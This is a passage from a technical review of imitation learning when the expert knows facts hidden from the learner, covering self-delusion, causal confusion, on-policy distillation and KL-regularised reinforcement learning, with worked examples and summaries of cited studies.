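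In their experiments, the shortfall did not increase significantly with episode length for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did increase for a bracket-matching task, and they attribute the increase to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

The most important condition is realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy. An expert who acts on a hidden θ violates this condition, because a learner that cannot see θ cannot follow the same policy, however large its model is.

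### Latching on to the first guess

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied experts who see a context that is hidden from the learner and stays fixed for the whole episode. They compared off-policy learners, which train on the expert's recordings, with on-policy learners, which train on situations their own actions led to. Off-policy learners often latch, repeating their previous action whatever happens. Earlier work on self-driving had reported this for steering, braking and acceleration.

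Their main test was a version of the five-armed bandit in which the learner sees only a signal, sometimes wrong, indicating whether the arm was correct. They varied the reliability of the expert and the signal, ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each setting, and checked whether the learner ended up making more mistakes than the expert. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner matched it in some settings and failed completely in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right a fifth of the time.

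The odds calculation from the original bandit also explains the boundary. Suppose the expert picks the right arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Whenever the off-policy learner pulls an arm, it multiplies that arm's odds against any other by 90/2.5 = 36. If the signal is 95% reliable, a negative result divides those odds by only 95/5 = 19, so the learner grows more confident in a wrong arm with each failure. If the signal is 99% reliable, a negative result divides the odds by 99, so the learner grows less confident in the wrong arm and eventually tries another.

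A more careless expert is easier to learn from here. The original bandit's expert is right 60% of the time, so a signal that is 95% reliable is more than enough to correct a wrong pull. Swamy and colleagues also observed this, and explain that a careless expert's recordings look more like the learner's own early behaviour.

A more general theorem bounds the learner's average shortfall per step over a very long episode. For an on-policy learner, the bound is its eventual error in matching the expert, multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. For an off-policy learner, the bound adds up all its errors, including the early ones, and in some problems the actual shortfall is that large. The on-policy learner eventually performs as well as the expert if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable.

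Two simulated robots gave similar results. One had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew, while the learner saw whether it was going too fast or too slow. The other learned its target only at step 200. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse on both robots, even though the history should have helped it work out the target. The added history did not cause a sharp decline for DAgger, whose predictions of the expert's actions eventually improved. Each result comes from four runs.

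### Stronger models as experts

In language-model training, the expert is now often another model. The student writes a response, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in it. This method, on-policy distillation, avoids the need for a person to label thousands of tokens. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) writes the loss at each token as

KL( teacher(next token | c, x, y so far) ‖ student(next token | x, y so far) )

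where x is the prompt, y is the response and c is extra information that only the teacher sees. The off-policy version has the same formula, but the teacher writes y.

When c contains the hidden facts, on-policy distillation is close to counterfactual teaching. The teacher gives a full distribution over actions instead of one action, and the student's best prediction is again the average over the possible values of c. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the teacher is the student's own model with a hint added to its prompt, and the hint is used only during training.

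Many systems use the reverse divergence, which swaps the student and teacher and does not generally produce the interventional policy. For example, suppose there are two equally likely hints and only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one token probability 0.9 under the first hint and 0.001 under the second. The loss above trains the student to give that token the average probability, about 0.45. The reverse loss leads to about 0.09, because it heavily penalises tokens that the teacher would almost never write under one of the hints.

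Zhang, Gai and colleagues (June 2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested whether on-policy distillation helps when the student can represent the expert. They created an expert by training a base model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original base model to imitate it. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, plain supervised fine-tuning matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster, which agrees with the theory of Foster and colleagues. When the expert was a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, fine-tuning the student on the expert's solutions to grade-school problems left it well short of the expert.

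Zhang and colleagues explain that gap without relying on compounding error. Suppose an expert nearly always gives a terse proof that the student cannot learn to produce, and only one time in 1,000 writes out a long solution that the student can learn. Few recordings are then useful. The researchers proved that the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to how rare the long solutions are, even if the whole response counts as a single action. A student that writes its own attempts can produce the long solution itself and have the expert score it.

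This works only if the teacher's scores favour correct answers among the responses the student can produce. Zhang and colleagues split the score into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder, such as a preference for short answers. They proved that the student does well if the remainder does not favour worse policies among those that score near the top. In their experiment, a student with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 25.0% to 32.8% on competition mathematics with one 7-billion-parameter teacher, but only to 27.1% with another of the same size.

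In these experiments, the students are too small or too different to copy the teacher, but both models see the same problem, so the experiments do not test a teacher that knows a fact hidden from the student. The theory also treats a response as a single action with no outside input partway through, whereas a coding agent runs tests and reads files as it works.

### Asking only when uncertain

DAgger queries the expert about every state in its training runs, then never again once training ends. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that never stops learning but queries the expert less and less often. It is meant for situations that cannot be restarted, such as a sales representative's relationship with a client.

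The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the expert, each with a probability. It updates these probabilities only on actions the expert chose, which also protects it from self-delusion. At each step it takes the most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the expert with the remaining probability. For example, if one model predicts a refund 70% of the time and a replacement 30%, and another predicts 50% for each, the imitator gives a refund 50% of the time, sends a replacement 30% of the time and asks the expert 20% of the time.

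Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of the imitator asking the expert tends towards zero and that, with high probability, the imitator's behaviour converges to the expert's. They also bounded the probability of any event that would be very unlikely with the expert in charge. This could matter for safety, because nobody has to list the dangerous events beforehand.

In a toy simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the expert. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the expert an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Only about three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked on roughly 4% of those steps.

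The proof itself promises far less. The expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions, w is the initial probability of the correct model and α sets how improbable a model must be before the imitator ignores it. With the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal initial probabilities, this comes to about 10⁵⁰, which says nothing useful about 32,768 steps.

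The guarantee also assumes that the list includes a correct model of the expert, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic, and that α is well below w, which is usually unknown. The results about events also require fairness, meaning that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. Fairness fails if the expert keeps receiving private information. For example, if the travel agent phones each client before choosing a restaurant, her recommendations will suit the client's mood that evening. An imitator that recommends each restaurant as often as she does, but without phoning, will do worse.

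### What the expert has to know

Counterfactual teaching works best when the hidden facts are available during training and missing only later. In a simulator, for example, the software records the position of every obstacle, so the expert can be given this information. Swamy and colleagues cite successes of this kind in motion planning, driving and walking robots. For mathematics problems, the teacher can read the worked solution.

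A teacher that lacks the hidden facts may pass on the error it should correct. In the technical support example, an ordinary teacher model has no server log either, so it may treat the student's guess of a database fault as an engineer's finding and assign high probability to instructions for repairing the database. The student would then learn to rely on its own guess. On-policy distillation can thus reduce compounding error without removing self-delusion, although none of the distillation experiments described above measured this.

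Giving the teacher more information does not always help. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) scored the same student responses with different material in the teacher's prompt, including the answer alone, a full solution and an unrelated solution. Extra context could widen the gap between teacher and student without making the training signal more useful. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a complete solution may be a poor guide for a student who has started with a different approach. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) says the benefit of extra information depends on how compatible the teacher and student are.

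An expert who knows everything never needs to gather information, so an engineer who has already read the log does not ask the customer for it. A student that averages over such experts will not ask for it either. It will suggest the database repair half the time and the network repair the other half, and learn from the result. That is acceptable when a wrong repair does little harm and can be undone. Otherwise, the student needs either an expert who shows how to act without the log or a reward for solving the problem.

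## Learning from recorded demonstrations when the expert knew more

Often the learner has only recordings and cannot ask the expert anything. It can then go wrong even if it sees everything the expert saw, because it may rely on something that did not influence the expert. This is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model learns from images of the road and the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

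Suppose the driver brakes five times in 1,000 recorded moments, for 20 moments each time, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it predicts 990 of the 1,000 actions correctly. But the policy never brakes when it controls the car, because the light can't come on until the car has braked. More recordings of the same kind would leave its accuracy at 99%.

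De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the learner's input in five standard tasks, including the video game Pong and a simulated hopping robot. Every policy came close to zero error on recordings held back from training. Yet the policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do well or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-back recordings and the score in play. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment with simulated driving, where a policy given the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

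### Testing which inputs matter

Any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs could be the one that influenced the expert. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to cover them all. For each training example, they draw a random mask of n ones and zeros, multiply each input by its entry in the mask, and give the network both the masked inputs and the mask. The trained network then contains a different policy for every mask.

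The right mask can't be identified from the recordings alone, because the brake light fits them about as well as the pedestrians do. If an expert is available, the software runs a mixture of the policies and picks out the situations where they disagree most, and the expert says what to do there. Otherwise, the software tries policies with different masks and records the total reward of each. In both cases it fits a score with one weight per input, so with 30 inputs it estimates 30 weights instead of testing a billion masks. This works well only if the effect of including an input is roughly the same whichever other inputs are included.

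De Haan and colleagues report that their method needed orders of magnitude fewer expert queries than DAgger, but it still requires an expert to query or a reward, and the recordings provide neither. Other methods replace these with more specific assumptions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses recordings alone, but assumes that the misleading input is the previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, also need no expert queries or reward, but they must be able to choose the state in which each demonstration starts. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that the expert used.

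The problem remains unsolved in robotics. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), robot policies still attend to irrelevant objects and camera angles, and some ignore spoken or written instructions. Each version of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

### Is self-delusion a kind of confounding?

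*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first presented in 2020) studies an expert who, unlike the one in the brake-light example, has information the learner lacks. The learner tries to copy how highway drivers accelerate, using footage filmed by drones. The drivers watch the tail light of the car in front, but the drones cannot see it. In the simplest version, the drivers always respond correctly and earn a reward of 1. A clone that reproduces their behaviour perfectly, given what the drones recorded, responds correctly half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5.

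This makes three problems that can look alike from outside:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | The learner relies on an input that did not influence the expert | The brake light | Remove the input |
| Hidden expert knowledge | The expert used information that the learner lacks | The tail light | Supply the information or a substitute |
| Self-delusion | The learner treats its own action as evidence of what an expert knew | The prize and the frog | Treat the action as an intervention |

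Researchers disagree about whether self-delusion is different from confounding in observational data. Ortega and colleagues say the two are unrelated, while Douglas and colleagues say that Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim had already described the same problem.

One argument for treating the two problems as one is that both need a hidden confounder, such as the tail light in the highway example or the location of the prize in the box problem. Both problems would disappear if the learner could see the confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also counts self-delusion as a case of hidden confounding.

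One reason to separate self-delusion from observational confounding is that confounding usually means an effect cannot be estimated from the data. The imitator in the five-armed bandit has nothing left to estimate from the data, yet self-delusion can still occur.

In the box problem, the imitator wins on its first guess only half the time because it lacks the expert's knowledge. Treating the guess as an intervention corrects what the imitator believes afterwards, but does not raise its chance of winning. Self-delusion and missing knowledge are related, since self-delusion cannot arise unless something hidden influenced the expert. But they are separate problems, because a method can solve one without solving the other.

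### When recordings are enough

Hidden knowledge does not always prevent imitation. Whether it does depends on the causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The highway diagram has these arrows:

Z → X, Z → L, Z → Y, L → X, L → Y, X → Y

X is the driver's acceleration, Z is the speed and position of the cars, L is the tail light, and Y is the reward. The drones record only X and Z.

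Zhang and colleagues give a test for such diagrams, the π-backdoor criterion. A set of variables Z passes if the learner can observe all of them when it acts and

(Y ⫫ X | Z) in the diagram without the arrows that leave X

where ⫫ means "is independent of". Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effect on the reward, so any association that remains between them must come from somewhere else. The criterion requires that holding Z fixed blocks every path that could carry such an association. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a collider, a variable at which two arrows on the path meet. A collider blocks a path by default, and holding it fixed opens the path.

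On the highway, the path X ← L → Y stays open because the learner cannot observe L, so the test fails. Now remove the arrow L → Y, so that the tail light influences the driver but affects the reward only through the driver's acceleration. The remaining paths are X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y, and holding Z fixed blocks both. The learner can then use

π(x | z) = P(x | z)

and match the drivers' average reward. It will not accelerate on the same occasions as they do. But for any given speeds and positions it accelerates equally often, and in this version nothing else matters.

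Zhang and colleagues proved that if a set of observable variables meets the criterion, copying the expert given those variables achieves the expert's performance. They also proved that if no set meets it, no policy learned from the recordings is guaranteed to match the expert in every environment that fits the diagram.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the test to sequences of actions in 2021. As Bareinboim and colleagues present it, each action Xᵢ with inputs Zᵢ must meet one of two conditions, in a diagram where all later actions already follow the imitator's policy:

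- Xᵢ no longer has any effect on Y.
- (Y ⫫ Xᵢ | Zᵢ) holds without the arrows that leave Xᵢ.

The first condition allows mistakes that later actions make irrelevant. Suppose an assistant writes a draft and then a final reply, and only the final reply reaches the customer. If the imitator writes the final reply from the customer's message alone, it does not matter how badly it copied the draft.

Failing the test means that an imitator has no guarantee of matching the expert, but the average loss can still be slight. Bareinboim and colleagues sampled 10,000 random environments for each of four diagrams and measured the average gap between expert and imitator. Cloning from inputs that passed the test left a gap of about 0.04%, which is sampling noise. The usual choices of input left gaps of up to 0.27%, and 0.19% on the diagram where no inputs passed. These environments were small, however, and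 the highway example shows how bad the worst cases can be.

### Using older history as an instrument

Shao and colleagues consider a further complication, which is noise that neither the expert nor the learner can see. In their example, airline staff set a profit margin for each ticket. They know about holidays and local events that the records leave out. The final price also depends on operating costs, which the staff do not know when they set the margin. The recorded action is therefore

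aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where π_E is the expert's policy, sₜ is the recorded state, uₜ is what only the expert knows and εₜ is the noise. If a cost increase lasts for several weeks, it raises this week's price and also affects the recent history. A clone that predicts the price from that history will attribute part of the cost increase to the staff's judgement and reproduce it as if it were a decision.

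Economists handle this kind of problem with an instrument. An instrument is a variable that is related to the input but unrelated to the noise, and that affects the outcome only through the input. Shao and colleagues use the older part of the history. If the noise k steps ago is independent of the noise now, the history up to that point, hₜ₋ₖ, carries no information about εₜ. The right policy π_h must then satisfy

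E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The policy's errors must average to zero for every possible older history. The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to predict the recent history and the current action from the older history. It then trains the policy on samples from that model, so the policy can learn only from variation that the older history explains. DML-IL outperformed earlier causal methods in a ticket-pricing simulation and several simulated robot tasks.

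The method needs no diagram of the particular task, but the user must know k or an upper limit for it, and the noise must add to the action rather than, say, multiply it. The older history must also still be informative about the present. The longer the noise lasts, the older the history the algorithm has to use, and the weaker the instrument becomes.

DML-IL removes the noise but does not recover the expert's hidden knowledge. It targets the expert's action given the history, averaged over what the expert might have known. That history includes past actions, which in the recordings reflect the expert's knowledge. Once the imitator is acting, the past actions are its own, but the formula still uses them as evidence of that knowledge, which is self-delusion. Shao and colleagues present their framework as covering this problem, but the policy they aim for does not seem to correct it.

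### Inferring the expert's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations and then maximises it, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, and multiplying a reward by ten does not change which policy is best.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who accelerates 90% of the time and otherwise fails to through error. Let Y be 1 if the driver accelerates and 0 if not, and let the reward be αY, where α is unknown. The recordings look the same for every value of α, so they cannot reveal whether accelerating is good or bad. The learner can still protect itself by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall:

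minimise over policies π, for the least favourable reward R: E[R(Y)] for the expert − E[R(Y)] for π

If the learner accelerates with probability p, it falls short of the expert by α(0.9 − p). When α might be positive or negative, any p other than 0.9 could do worse than the expert, so the safe choice is to copy the expert exactly. If the learner knows that α is positive, even without knowing its size, it should always accelerate, which earns α instead of the expert's 0.9α.

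Hidden knowledge can also mislead inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the car in front slows down half the time, and the driver sees this but the learner does not. If the driver always responds correctly, the recordings show good results whether or not the driver accelerated. Every policy would then look equally good under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but a policy of always accelerating succeeds only half the time. The causal version restricts the policy to a minimal set of inputs that passes the sequential test. The learner can then work out from the recordings what would happen if it followed such a policy. In this example no set of inputs passes, so the causal version cannot be used.

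In a simulation where suitable inputs did exist, causal cloning matched the expert, ordinary cloning and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did worse, and causal inverse reinforcement learning did better. However, Bareinboim and colleagues had specified in advance that higher values of two of the five outcome features were better, and causal inverse reinforcement learning needed this small piece of engineered reward to beat the expert reliably.

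### An ant, a maze and a compass

These examples involve one or two decisions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tries causal imitation on tasks with up to 2,000 steps. In the first, a simulated ant with eight joints has to cross a maze in a wind that nobody can observe. The expert knows which way the ant's body is facing, but the imitator has to rely on a compass needle that the wind deflects.

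The compass is a collider, because the ant's orientation and the wind both move it. Using it as an input opens this path:

Y ← wind → compass ← orientation → X

In the recordings, the compass helps predict when the expert turns. When the wind changes, the readings no longer mean the same thing, and an imitator that relies on them steers into walls. The causal methods ignore the compass and use position, joint angles and velocities. The imitator still lacks the expert's knowledge of its orientation, so it can't imitate the expert exactly, but Tagor and colleagues expected the other inputs to make up for most of the missing information. In their other task, which has the same structure, a humanoid robot with 21 joints crosses a maze during earth tremors, with a vibration sensor in place of knowledge of its own velocity.

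Applying the sequential test to a whole episode is slow. It took about seven seconds for one step and over four hours for 2,000 steps, and the list of inputs kept growing as the episode went on. Tagor and colleagues therefore use a sliding window. They assume that no influence reaches back more than k steps, even through hidden variables, and that the same causal structure repeats at every step. They choose inputs using a diagram of k + 1 steps and apply that choice throughout the episode. They proved that if the assumptions hold, the chosen inputs pass the full test. They used k = 10 for the ant and k = 2 for the humanoid. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with 0 or 100. The k-step assumption suits gusts of wind better than a hidden fact that lasts for a whole episode, such as which arm of the bandit is best.

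They compared four ways of learning, each with and without the misleading sensor:

- **BC** is behaviour cloning.
- **GAIL** trains a classifier to tell the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards behaviour that the classifier takes for the expert's.
- **SQIL** gives a reward of 1 for every step in the expert's recordings and 0 for every step of the imitator's own, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning.
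- **IQ-Learn** learns the long-run value Q of each action and derives the reward from it, as r = Q(z, x) − γV(z′), where z is the current input, x is the action and V(z′) is the value of the situation that follows.

The causal versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn are new. Only BC learns from recordings alone, because the other methods also practise in the simulator. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which each one reached the goal:

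| Maze | Expert | Causal BC | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Causal BC's success rate, as a share of the expert's, fell from 88.9% in the medium ant maze to 71.2% in the large ant maze and 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze. Successful runs in these mazes took roughly 300, 700 and over 1,000 steps, respectively, so small errors had more time to compound. Causal GAIL's share fell from 84.6% to 13.1% and then 0% across the same mazes. Its policy has to get through most of the maze on its own before the classifier can give useful feedback on the last part, and in the longer mazes it rarely got that far.

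Tagor and colleagues report that the new methods reach 90% of the expert's success rate on average. This matches the methods' average success rate divided by the expert's, a calculation that gives easier mazes more weight. In individual mazes, the percentage ranges from 43% to 114%. Averaging the percentages from the four mazes gives 93% for Causal SQIL but only 75% for Causal IQ-Learn. The results above 100% are weak evidence that an imitator can beat its expert without knowing anything about the reward. The 114% compares the imitator's 8% success rate with the expert's 7%, the imitator was tested on only 100 episodes, and each method had only three training runs.

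The non-causal methods did as well as the causal ones during training, but failed completely in the ant mazes and almost completely in the medium humanoid maze when the wind or the tremors changed. No test under the original conditions would have revealed the problem.

The correction matters more when the wind disturbs the compass more. At 15% of the full disturbance, three of the four non-causal methods reached the goal of the medium ant maze about 80% of the time, close to their causal versions. At 50%, the success rates of non-causal SQIL and IQ-Learn fell to zero, and GAIL's fell to 40%. In the large maze, even at 15%, Causal SQIL succeeded 51.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the best non-causal method.

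### Why wider coverage does not help

Tagor and colleagues constructed a one-step example in which causal confusion occurs even though the recordings cover every situation the learner faces. Better coverage therefore won't always solve the problem, although some researchers attribute it to covariate shift, which means that the learner ends up in situations the recordings did not cover.

A traveller chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. A quarter of days are windy, so the two routes are equally good on average. Neither the expert nor the imitator can detect the wind. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The imitator has a compass that shows the correct direction on calm days and the opposite one on windy days.

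| Policy | Success, windy on 1/4 of days | Success, windy on 3/4 of days |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Imitator that ignores the compass and copies the expert's proportions | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Imitator that follows the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |

The compass points to the expert's most likely choice, so a clone that always picks the most likely action follows it. But on windy days, following it leads the traveller down the exposed route two-thirds of the time, and that route always fails in wind. Tagor and colleagues proved that reweighting the recorded situations during training cannot fix this, because following the compass is the best prediction in every situation and so remains the best under any weighting. Causal adjustment does not replace coverage either, since Causal BC drifted off course in the large ant maze even with the right inputs.

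### Who supplies the diagram?

The main objection to these methods is that someone has to know the causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues knew the compass was misleading because they wrote the simulator. Their causal and non-causal methods differ only in their inputs, so the experiment shows that removing the compass helps, but not whether someone who hadn't written the simulator would know to remove it.

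Recordings alone are not enough, in general, to determine the causal diagram. In the highway example, whether imitation is possible depends on whether the tail light affects the reward directly, through the arrow L → Y. The drones recorded neither L nor Y, so the recordings would be identical with or without that arrow.

Learning part of the diagram is more realistic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the random masks of de Haan and colleagues to a simulated two-armed robot that had to pass a cube from one hand to the other. They trained it with six irrelevant cubes on the table and tested it without them. The standard policy did far worse after the change, and the version with learned masks held up much better. But they chose the final mask by intervening on the trained policy, so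 this method also needed more than recordings. It can also only select among things that the robot's cameras see, so it can't reveal that the expert was looking at something else.

A diagram can be useful without being perfect. It contains only arrows, with no strengths or formulas, and in practice designers mainly need to decide which inputs to leave out. In the medium ant maze, leaving out an almost accurate compass lowered one method's result by four percentage points and did not affect the others, while keeping a badly disturbed one reduced every method to zero. Leaving out a doubtful sensor was therefore safer there, but it might not be where that sensor is the only source of an essential fact.

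Designers can make such judgements about a robot because they know what each sensor measures and what might disturb it. Technical support threads have no comparable list of variables. In the earlier example, the server log influenced both the engineer's reply and whether the repair worked, as the tail light does on the highway. If the log is missing from the threads, the backdoor test fails. The practical remedy is to give the assistant access to the log, but someone first has to notice that engineers were reading it.

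## How reinforcement learning reshapes a pre-trained model

In reinforcement learning, the support assistant suggests a repair, a grader checks whether the checkout page works again, and the optimiser makes the replies that worked more likely. The designers need a reward and a system on which the assistant can try out repairs, but they do not need a causal diagram or any knowledge of what the engineers were reading.

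### One training step

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out how the general theory applies to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. The grader scores each one.
3. The software subtracts the average score. What remains is the response's advantage.
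4. The optimiser lowers −advantage × log P(response).

The last line is the behaviour cloning loss, except that the response comes from the model instead of an expert and the loss is weighted by the advantage. If the advantage is negative, the step makes the response less likely.

According to Yang and colleagues, two algorithms dominate current practice. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected score and limits how far one update can move the policy. GRPO replaces the second network with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Nearly all methods credit every step of a response with the full final score, so a mistaken step in a response that ends well gets as much credit as the step that corrected it.

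In another version of the support example, database and network faults are equally likely, but the assistant can now ask the customer for the server log. With the log, it always finds the right repair. The designers give a reward of 1 if the first repair works and 0 if it does not, and they deduct 0.1 for asking a question.

| First reply | Probability before training | Average reward | Advantage |
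|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the database | 45% | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| Repair the network | 45% | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| Ask for the log | 10% | 0.9 | +0.36 |

The average reward over all replies is 0.54, so training shifts probability towards asking. Results from single attempts vary much more than the averages in the table. A database repair that happens to work has an advantage of +0.46, so the training step reinforces it even though it was a guess. One that fails has an advantage of −0.54. The repair's small negative average advantage only becomes clear over many attempts, which is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many samples.

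### The target that a KL penalty creates

Repeated without limit, this step would produce an assistant that always sends the single highest-scoring reply, in exactly the same words. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it, because the expected reward is highest when all the probability sits on the best sequence. Trainers therefore commonly maximise

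E[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where x is a response drawn from the policy π, r(x) is its reward, π₀ is the pre-trained model and β sets the price of moving away from it. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over those responses. The best policy under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β·log Z, and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes

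β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The policy does not affect the first term, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this identity, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for whole agent trajectories. But an agent can reweight only its own actions, so it may not reach the target if its customers reply unpredictably.

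Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The pre-trained model is the prior, exp(r/β) plays the part of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the support example, the prior odds of asking for the log are 1 to 9. Asking earns 0.4 more than guessing, so the update multiplies those odds by exp(0.4/β):

| β | Factor in favour of asking | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
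| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 86% |

"Evidence" is a slightly odd word here, because nobody has observed anything and the designers decide how much the reward counts by choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a very weak penalty to an update on absolute truth and a strong one to a modest update. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to strategies and finds that a small β again drives the model towards a single dominant strategy, even if the starting model gave them all some probability.

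Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the text, while some methods that approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They infer that successful fine-tuning depends on getting close to the target rather than on maximising reward. But their target contains the reward, so the argument does not show that the reward is unnecessary. The argument also suits open-ended writing better than program repair, where one correct solution is usually enough. They acknowledge a case for caring only about the best output in tasks such as translation, though they see benefits in keeping the whole distribution even there.

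### Guesses judged by their results

When the assistant guesses during reinforcement learning that a fault is in the database, half the time the fault is actually in the network. Instructions for repairing the database therefore earn an average reward of 0.5, and so do instructions for repairing the network. The assistant gets no extra reward for treating its guess as an engineer's finding.

It brings no penalty either, as long as those are the only two options. After its own guess, the pre-trained assistant is nine times as likely to choose the database repair as the other one. Both repairs earn the same reward, so exp(r/β) is the same for both, and the optimum keeps the nine-to-one ratio. But asking for the log can now become more likely than either repair. Reinforcement learning thus corrects the behaviour that follows from a delusion only where that behaviour lowers the reward. The assistant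 might go on saying that it is 90% sure, unless the reward depends on whether its stated confidence is right.

A model that also learns to predict the results of its own actions gets a more direct correction. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten bits of the code are always the same and five vary. They trained a small transformer on recorded games by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches, whichever ones it flipped. They then fine-tuned it on its own games, with the failures marked as such.

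Delusion, measured as the KL divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. For scale, a model that is certain of success when the real chance is one in four would score 1.39. The success rate hardly moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because a model can't learn a new lock's five varying bits from old locks. A model trained for as long on random play, without any expert games, opened only 0.05% of the locks. Nearly all the skill here came from the expert games, and training on the model's own games mainly corrected its predictions.

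Retraining a model on its own output helps when the new data also include something the model did not write, in this case whether the padlock opened. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a model's own text to the training corpus and retraining on it will confirm the model's delusions.

### Asking a predictor for success

*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) describes a method halfway between imitation and reinforcement learning. It uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the action from the situation and the reward that followed. At run time, the user asks for a high reward. Bad episodes are also useful for training because they show which actions led to a low reward. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021, works this way. It learns P(action | state, R), where R is the total reward still to come, and the user sets R.

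*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) explains why this fails when the outcome depends partly on chance, even with unlimited data. Suppose a player can take a sure 3 euros or a gamble that pays 10 euros one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In every recorded episode that earned 10 euros, the player gambled, so a model asked for 10 euros gambles every time and earns 1 euro on average.

Ortega and colleagues describe a related error that starts with the choice of the goal. Setting R to "success" is an action and carries no information about the hidden state, but the model treats it as an observation that the episode ended in success.

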